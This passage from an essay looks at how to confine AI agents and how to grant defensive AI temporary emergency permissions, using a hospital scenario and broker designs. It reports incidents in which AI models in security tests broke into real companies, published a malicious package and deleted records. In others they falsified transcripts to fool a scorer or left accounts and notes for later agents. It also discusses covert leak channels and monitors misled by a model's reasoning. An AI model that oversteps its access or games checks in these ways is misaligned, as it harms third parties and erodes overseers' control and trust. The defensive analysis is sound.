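Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. A program with a memory can store the data until its owner next runs it. More subtly, the program could encode information in the bill it sends, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program detects. Unlike a wrong calculation, which leaves evidence in the program's results, a leak generally leaves no sign.

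Lampson first required that a confined program be memoryless, keeping nothing from one use to the next. Also forbidding it to call other programs would stop the leaks, but he judged this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. Instead, every program it calls must be either confined too or trusted to block all leaks. An easier option is to limit how fast information can get out. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

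Most AI agents fail the first condition because their *context*, the text they work from, contains what they have read during the task. Parkinson and colleagues account for this in their ceiling on combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out. The issuer of the agent's permissions keeps these properties on record for the whole session, even after the permissions that introduced them have ended.

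Suppose an agent that handles messages from the public gets access to private code for 20 minutes. An hour later it asks to post on a public page. It can no longer open the code, but the code may still be in its context, so the issuer refuses. Only discarding the session clears the record. The agent can't start a new session itself, and any agents it creates inherit its properties.

The rule assumes that ending a session erases its memory and temporary files. It also can't control data that the agent has already passed to an unrelated party. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee for commit-time authorization likewise excludes information already disclosed. The rule can also block harmless work. For example, a developer who wants an agent to publish some formerly private code would need an exception from the owner, or a trusted process that cleans the material and hands it to a separate session.

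### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several organisations found that AI models had acted on real systems during security tests. The tests resembled emergency grants in that the testers had removed some of the usual safeguards from a capable system for a limited time and expected the effects to stay within the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared in July, and a longer assessment that Anthropic published in September added a fourth incident. In all four, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The outcomes included:

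- One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Another attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Two more models broke into other organisations' systems. One of them stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

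The public repository's security systems removed the package, but that did not undo the installations or make the credentials secret again. Anthropic did not find a January incident until August, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures. After further study it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. But it found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions, work with other agents or pursue goals beyond their tasks. The incidents are therefore good evidence that effects can spread far beyond a supposed boundary, but weak evidence that AI systems use temporary access to gather power for later.

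Other organisations reported similar failures:

- OpenAI's models broke into parts of its own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May but reportedly retrieved no information, as Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, explains. Google had been one of the few AI labs without such a disclosure, Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted.
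- AISI's *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer refused an agent's malicious code.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results. This count doesn't show how common such behaviour is without the total number of tests.

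### What an AI system can keep

Lasting gains fall into at least seven kinds, and some are much easier to find and remove than others.

Information is usually the hardest to take back. A log may show that an agent opened a file, but not what the agent will do with the contents. The owner can sometimes make the information worthless, for instance by changing a exposed password within minutes, but nobody can do this for a patient's diagnosis.

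*Copies* can be of data or of the AI itself. During the OpenAI incident, agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. Deleting a public copy is easy, but the owner can't be sure nobody downloaded it first. A copy of the AI would be worse because it could keep acting after the original lost its permissions. Large models take up a lot of storage and need powerful hardware, so a copy should be easier to notice than a stolen password. In its July report, Anthropic said none of its models had copied itself out.

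An organisation can list the *accounts and credentials* on its own systems and cancel any it doesn't recognise, but it can't do this on other organisations' systems. One agent in AISI's tests left accounts on GitHub with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used the accounts. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agent had left. When an organisation doesn't know which credentials an intruder saw, it may have to replace far more than the intruder took. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. Each replacement takes work and can interrupt a program that relied on the old credential.

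*Changes to permissions or logs* are easy to find if the owner has a reliable earlier version to compare. Otherwise the owner may have to rebuild the system. Restoring a permission doesn't reveal everything that happened while it was altered, and no procedure can determine for every system how far a permission could have spread. Altered logs can also hide whatever else was gained. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the OpenAI incident had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The changes were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, but such changes could also mislead a human investigator.

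*Spent money and computing power* generally show up on a bill. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave them access to AI models at METR's expense and used a substantial amount of credit, according to METR (2026). Cancelling a stolen key stops further spending, but it doesn't recover the computing time already used, and the thief keeps the results.

*New skills* can outlast a grant if the developer trains the AI on what it did during the grant, or if the AI keeps notes. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the main model in its incident more likely to use similar techniques later. Tests before and after a grant can reveal a new skill, but only if someone thinks to test for it. The developer can return to an earlier version of the model, but loses any useful improvements made since. OpenAI quarantined the main model and paused some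 training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The last thing that can't be taken back is people's dependence on the AI. Suppose a defender AI runs a company's network under repeated emergency grants for a year, and the engineers who used to do the work leave. The company can still withdraw the permissions, but doing so would leave its network undefended. It can't see this dependence in its logs, but it would discover it by switching the AI off for a planned day. Hiring and training new staff might then take months.

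Hugging Face had a milder problem when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own machines and now advises others to have one ready before an incident.

### How short grants add up

Expiry dates limit each grant, but an organisation may make many grants. Suppose an AI makes lasting gains at an average rate of *r* per hour of extra access. The chance of at least one in *T* hours is

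1 − e^(−*rT*).

With an invented rate of 0.02 per hour, the chance is 2% for a one-hour grant and 38% for a one-day grant. Fifty separate one-hour grants give a 63% chance, the same as one fifty-hour grant. An organisation that would accept a total risk of 5% could allow about two and a half hours of access, however it divided them.

A fast AI may do in an hour what the estimate assumed would take a day. The rate *r* is then 0.48 per hour, and a single one-hour grant carries the 38% risk. A sensible grant would therefore limit the number of actions as well as the time. Hugging Face's log of the attack, which took place mostly over a weekend, contained more than 17,000 events. Narrower permissions or better isolation would lower *r*. If they cut it from 0.02 to 0.002, the risk over fifty hours would fall from 63% to about 10%.

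The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- The rate may not be constant, and much of the risk may come in the first few seconds. If each grant also carried a 1% risk at the moment it began, fifty one-hour grants would give a 78% chance of a lasting gain, compared with 64% for one fifty-hour grant.
- Nobody knows the true rate. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI never makes lasting gains and an even chance that its rate is 0.04. The average is still 0.02, but the risk over fifty hours is 43% instead of 63%.
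- Gains can help each other. An AI that has obtained one password may find the next more easily.
- A system with aims of its own might behave well until a grant gave it an unusually good opportunity. A clean record over many small grants would then be poor evidence about a large one.
- All gains count equally, although a leaked memo does far less harm than a hidden administrator account. The model also gives no credit for finding and removing a gain.

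*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes that a trusted program keep a running total of possible harm across all of an owner's agents. For each action, the program adds the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo it, and it refuses the next action if the total would exceed a limit. In a controlled study, groups of agents ran up as much as 48 times the permitted risk when each action was checked separately, while the budget kept every run within the limit when losses were counted correctly.

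This works only if the charges are correct. Mohammadi describes setting them as the main open problem, partly because an agent may understate the risk of its proposed action and because several losses can have one cause. The charge for reading a document would be especially hard to set when nobody yet understands the document's importance.

### Preventing and removing lasting gains

Four measures cover much of the problem, but each leaves some kinds of gain untouched.

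| Measure | What it can prevent or remove | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Use a disposable copy of the AI and delete it afterwards | Information in its context, and skills it learned during the grant | Anything it wrote or sent elsewhere, new accounts, spending, dependence |
| Run the AI in an isolated environment | Copies, accounts and purchases outside that environment | Information and changes inside it, dependence |
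| Give the AI no write access to permissions or logs | Wider permissions and hidden tampering | Information, copies, accounts elsewhere, spending, dependence |
| Rebuild the affected systems afterwards | Hidden programs, local accounts and altered settings | Information, anything outside those systems, spending, dependence |

A disposable copy of the AI is the nearest equivalent to Lampson's memoryless program, but deleting it isn't enough if it can leave notes. OpenAI ran its agents separately, yet they left messages in a shared software service that other agents could read. Operators will also want a report from the AI before they delete it, and the report could carry a secret or an instruction to the next copy. A short form with fixed choices is safer than free text. Investigators also need a full log, and they should keep it where later copies of the AI can't read it.

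A defender is hard to isolate because it has to reach the systems it protects, but it can still be cut off from everything else. The 2026 tests show two ways this can fail. Anthropic's partner had left a connection open, and OpenAI's agents found flaws in a service they were allowed to use. Checking for open connections before each grant would catch the first problem but might miss the second.

Barring the AI from changing permissions also limits how it can respond to an attack, when it may need to disable stolen accounts. A separate program could disable accounts at the AI's request, except for the supervisors' accounts. The AI would then have no direct access to the permission system, although a mistake in the program could still give the AI too much power.

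Rebuilding works only if the new system lacks the weakness that let the AI in. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt the affected service and revoked the agents' credentials, but agents regained internet access the same day. Any backup used must also be older than the damage. If a change went unnoticed for seven months, as Anthropic's January incident did, a company that kept backups for only three months would have no clean copy to restore.

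All of this is easier if someone notices the problem early, but the search can be a large job. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident. It later scanned roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. An AI reviewer can also be misled. A new set of monitors that Anthropic tested on the old incidents missed the malicious package because they accepted the model's own reasoning that the environment was simulated.

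Some harm happens too quickly for clean-up to help. When nobody could undo the misuse of a permission, Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding the permission or requiring approval each time the agent uses it.

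## Giving a defensive AI extra power for a limited time

The argument for giving a defensive AI emergency permissions is that attackers won't wait while it gets approval, but it would be dangerous if it had broad permissions all the time. So its permissions should expand when an attack begins and shrink when the attack ends.

### Do defenders need the attacker's freedoms?

A defender mostly works on its owner's machines, while an attacker has to get into someone else's. The defender therefore needs few unusual permissions to patch a flaw, isolate an infected computer or restore files from a backup.

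Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations had used a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for weaknesses and had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Letting an AI install its own patches might help, but a company can decide whether to allow that for each program before any emergency.

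Defenders need many of an attacker's capabilities. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. A defender can try such attacks on a test copy of its own software, so it needs few of the permissions that an attacker takes for itself.

The case for extra permissions is stronger when the safe response is itself harmful. For example, isolating a hospital's laboratory stops the intruder but also stops test results. The case is also stronger when an attack comes from other people's hijacked computers, because the permissions of the attacked system's owner don't extend to those machines.

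Giving a defensive AI permanent power is dangerous, and granting the power only for short periods reduces the danger less than it seems to. If the AI has broad permissions for 20 hours a year instead of all 8,760, a fault that occurs at random is 438 times less likely to happen while it has them. But an attacker who can set off the alarm can choose when the AI gets the permissions, and an AI with hidden aims can wait until it has them to act.

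That leaves a fairly small set of actions for emergency grants. These actions must be urgent, outside the defender's ordinary permissions and too dangerous to allow all the time.

### Restricted models for vetted defenders

The best-known programmes for defenders give extra power to firms and their staff, not to AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April by giving Mythos Preview to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large organisations to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. In October it moved the members into the top tier of a wider scheme, whose terms it sets out in *Cyber Verification Program*.

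| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, after a review that involves the US government | Up to 25 | None |

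In every tier, Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Defense Access customers must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

These grants change an AI's permissions but not its capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted model is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available with stricter safeguards.

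OpenAI now runs its Trusted Access for Cyber programme under the name Daybreak. Its Blue tier reduces refusals on some models for defensive work. The Red tier also covers authorized test attacks and is open only to organisations. Customers who have only Blue still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model went first to a small number of customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused.

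In OpenAI's Codex app, reduced refusals are off by default, and an approved user turns them on for a request. This keeps routine work under the usual safeguards, but the user needs nobody else's consent to turn them on. OpenAI also requires individuals to have a physical security key. Customers may give access only to their own staff, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion. OpenAI's published terms include no end date for approvals.

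Both programmes are closer to a standing privilege than to an emergency grant, because approved customers have access whether or not anyone is attacking them. They are also of little use to a company that applies during an attack, since even the fastest review has a target of two days. The AI can access a network only if the customer allows it, so each customer still has to decide what the AI may access.

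Developers or their cloud partners control the machines that the models run on, so access can end quickly. In 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A defender that depends on a hosted model can therefore lose access because of a decision it had no part in.

### Two people to reach the weights

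Withdrawing access works only while the developer controls every copy of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards.

In 2023 Anthropic recommended that AI developers give nobody permanent access to the systems most critical to their models, and require a colleague to approve temporary access, much as Google does for its servers. When it adopted its stricter ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, Anthropic said its measures included two-party authorization for access to model weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that store them. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 28 hours, which would give someone a chance to notice the transfer.

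Here the power goes to an employee. The rule would also stop a defender AI that had one employee's credentials, but it would not stop an AI that had stolen credentials from two employees. A defender AI does not need access to any model's weights, including its own, even in an emergency.

### Warrants to delete malware

The closest precedent for acting on other people's computers comes from the courts. The US Justice Department says hackers backed by the Chinese government used malware called PlugX to control computers and steal from them. French police and the French security company Sekoia found a way to send infected computers the malware's own self-delete command.

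In August 2024 the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania to send that command to computers in the United States. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Eleven days later, the department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The FBI had tested the command beforehand and said it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers.

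The court gave this power to the FBI, not to an AI. Agents could do one thing to one kind of infection, and had to go back to the court to continue. A judge could plausibly let agents use an AI to send a tested command in the same way. Writing a warrant for a program that has to improvise would be much harder. PlugX stayed the same while the FBI tested the command and the court considered it, but a rogue AI might rewrite itself after the first deletion.

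### RAND on hunter/killer AI

Vermeer (2025) considered that harder case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. The paper examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

Two of the options would do enormous damage. One is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics below. Strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land might take 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike. The other is to shut down the internet, which would cripple essential services and probably wouldn't work completely.

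The remaining option was to release AI tools against the rogue AI. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. *Hunter/killer AI* would follow it onto infected systems and remove it. This would require:

- the ability to break into new systems and stay there;
- the ability to contain or remove an adaptable opponent that also has substantial computing power;
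- continued human control, or aims that match those of humans.

Vermeer doubts that the last two are compatible, because a hunter that has to respect limits may lose to an opponent that has none. The hunter might compensate with more computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other options. They could also escape control, and the rogue AI might exploit their weaknesses.

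An expiry date doesn't suit this kind of tool well, because the tool must first establish itself on other people's machines and so would make lasting gains by design. To shut it down, its owners would need an off switch that reached every copy. Vermeer treats such a switch as desirable but optional for digital vermin, partly because the rogue AI might find it and use it.

The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing up a network or cutting power to a data centre, so it is poor support for using hunter/killer AI against an ordinary intrusion, where those measures are available. Vermeer's conclusions emphasise preventing the kind of crisis the paper considers and planning for it with other countries.

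A RAND exercise also raised doubts about whether defenders would know who or what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so widely. Their priorities were faster analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

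The exercise collected opinions and did not test any defence, but the problem of attribution matters for emergency grants. If a grant takes effect only when someone establishes that a rogue AI is responsible, it may come too late or for the wrong reason. It is safer to tie the grant to damage that sensors can measure, such as files disappearing in bulk. Resilience doesn't depend on attribution. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also work against one that obeyed a criminal, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power.

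### One attack, minute by minute

Suppose a group of three hospitals uses a defender AI. Before any attack, its board sorts the defender's possible actions into four classes. A separate program, the issuer, controls the permissions. (All the details and numbers are invented.)

| Actions | Whose consent they need | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs, quarantine files, isolate one office computer at a time | None, because the defender always has these permissions | It doesn't |
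| Isolate up to 200 office computers, suspend ordinary staff accounts | The board's, given in advance for attacks that independent sensors detect | After 30 minutes, unless the on-call engineer renews it |
| Suspend an administrator's account, cut off a laboratory or ward | The on-call engineer's and the duty clinical manager's | After 60 minutes |
| Change its own permissions, logs or approvers; delete backups; suspend supervisors' accounts; copy itself; enter outside machines | Nobody can consent | The defender never gets it |

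The attack comes early on a Sunday:

- *02:10.* Sensors that the defender can't alter record 12 office computers encrypting shared files in bulk.
- *02:11.* The issuer opens the prepared grant until 02:41 and telephones both people on call. The defender isolates the 12 computers and 38 others that have been in contact with them.
- *02:16.* Encryption starts again elsewhere. The defender traces it to a stolen administrator's account, and asks to suspend the account and cut off the laboratory, where the intruder is also active. The issuer sends both approvers the exact commands and the sensor readings.
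- *02:20.* The engineer agrees to both actions.
- *02:23.* The clinical manager agrees to suspend the account but not to cut off the laboratory, which is matching blood for a patient in surgery. The issuer grants only the part that both accepted, until 03:23.
- *02:24.* The defender suspends the account, and the encryption stops. It has reached another 90 computers since 02:16.
- *02:41.* The intruder is still trying other accounts, so the engineer renews the first grant until 03:11.
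- *02:50.* The defender finds that the intruder's commands come from a hijacked server at a dental practice. It may not enter that machine. The engineer blocks the server's address and reports it to the hosting company and the police.
- *03:11 and 03:23.* The intruder has given up, nobody renews the grants, and both end. The isolated computers and the suspended account stay as they are until staff restore them.

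Before the next shift, engineers delete the defender's working copy, replace every password it could have seen, and compare current permissions with a copy from the day before to check whether any extra access remains.

The second signature was useful because the clinical manager knew about the surgery and the engineer didn't. But waiting for both people took seven minutes, and most of the 90 computers were lost in that time. If the defensive AI could suspend any administrator on its own, a forged login record could trick it into locking out the people who repair the network. The board might compromise by letting it suspend one administrator's account for ten minutes while it waits for an answer.

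The board also has to decide what happens if nobody answers the phone. It could name a third person to call and, after ten minutes without an answer, let the defender disconnect the office network from the internet for 20 minutes. That would block the intruder's commands but disrupt some email, and an engineer could easily reverse it.

### A design that gives the AI no emergency credentials

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, propose nearly the opposite arrangement for AI agents that manage cloud systems. Agents have no credentials for changing anything, in normal times or in an emergency. Instead, a change goes through these steps:

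1. The agent proposes an exact change, such as opening one network port to certain addresses.
2. An admission service checks the proposal against the organisation's policies and signs a certificate for that change, valid for a limited time.
3. When the time comes to act, a separate program, the broker, checks that the request matches the certificate and that nobody has used, revoked or outlasted it. It also checks that the policy is still current and that the target system hasn't changed materially since the approval.
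4. The broker creates a short-lived credential limited to that change, carries the change out and signs a record of the result.

Only people can use break-glass accounts, which are separate from the agents' route and have their own login, authorization and audit. In an emergency, operators can also reduce what agents can do by advancing a shared revocation counter, which invalidates outstanding certificates. The broker doesn't act if it can't reach the service that keeps the counter.

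This removes much of the risk of emergency grants. The agent never holds a password, so it has none to keep when the grant ends, and anyone who hijacks the agent still has to get each action past the admission service and the broker. But the guarantee depends on every production system refusing changes made any other way, so one forgotten administrator key would defeat it.

The design suits routine work better than defence. A network under attack changes constantly, so the broker may reject certificates because the target has changed within the last minute. An intruder who cuts the link to the revocation service stops every agent that works through the broker, including the defensive AI. People with break-glass accounts could take over, but they may be asleep when the attack happens.

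The two approaches can be combined. In the hospital example, the defender would choose which computers to isolate, and a broker with prepared emergency rules would check the choice and isolate them. For actions on the owner's own systems, this looks better than giving the defender a temporary administrator's account, because it would be almost as fast and leave the defender with no credentials to keep. It can't help a hunter/killer AI, which has to act on machines where no trusted broker is running.

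### Objections

A faster attack could have encrypted every office computer within those seven minutes. Replacing people with AI approvers would save time, but AI systems tend to make the same errors as each other. Most urgent actions don't need live approval if people have chosen them in advance and can reverse them. People should still decide on actions that could kill a patient or that nobody can undo. Some attacks will be too fast even for this arrangement, and the hospitals will then depend on backups that neither the attacker nor the defender could delete. Human approvers also have to review each request carefully, since people approve nearly all routine prompts, including dangerous ones.

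Attackers may also want to trigger the grant. They can create a real emergency with little effort by encrypting a dozen office computers. Independent sensors stop the defender from inventing an attack, but they don't show whether someone staged a real one to trigger the response. The board should therefore ask what an attacker who already controlled the defender could do with each prepared permission. With the first grant, the attacker could isolate 200 office computers and suspend ordinary staff accounts, which would be disruptive but not disastrous. If the grant covered administrators' accounts or backups, the attacker might be able to take over the hospitals. Limiting the number of automatic grants per day would also help, although an attacker could use up the allowance before the main attack.

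A misaligned defender is harder to deal with, because it might behave perfectly until it had enough power to ignore its supervisors. Developers train models not to overreach. For example, OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Such training should reduce the kind of carelessness that led AI models into real companies' systems during tests. But a misaligned model that was pretending to be aligned would also stay in scope while it expected someone to check.

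A buyer also cannot rely on the developer's word. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. This is less reassuring for defender AIs than for most other uses, because organisations want the most capable defender they can get, and the main reason for thinking the risk low gets weaker as capabilities grow.

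A defensive AI might have bad aims, so it should receive only permissions that would be tolerable even then. The broker and the list of forbidden actions help because they don't depend on the AI's motives. They limit the damage but don't eliminate it. A hostile defender could still ignore a real intrusion or isolate the wrong computers at the worst time. The permissions for hunter/killer AI would not be tolerable, because it would need wide powers on machines where nobody could enforce a limit.

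Finally, whoever declares the emergency may not want it to end. During a crisis, a security chief gets a bigger budget and faces fewer questions, and a supplier that charges by the hour earns more. As with governments' emergency powers, an end date restrains the holder only if someone else must approve any renewal. The hospital group could let the engineer renew once, then require approval from a manager outside the security team. The defender's own reports should never be enough to start or extend a grant.

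A temporary grant of power works less well when nobody can tell whether the emergency is over. An intruder may hide in a network for months, and after a worldwide hunt for a rogue AI, nobody would be able to prove that every copy was gone. If the grant lasts until the threat is gone, it may never end. The grant should instead end on a fixed date, and anyone who wants another should have to show what the first one achieved and why ordinary permissions can't finish the job.
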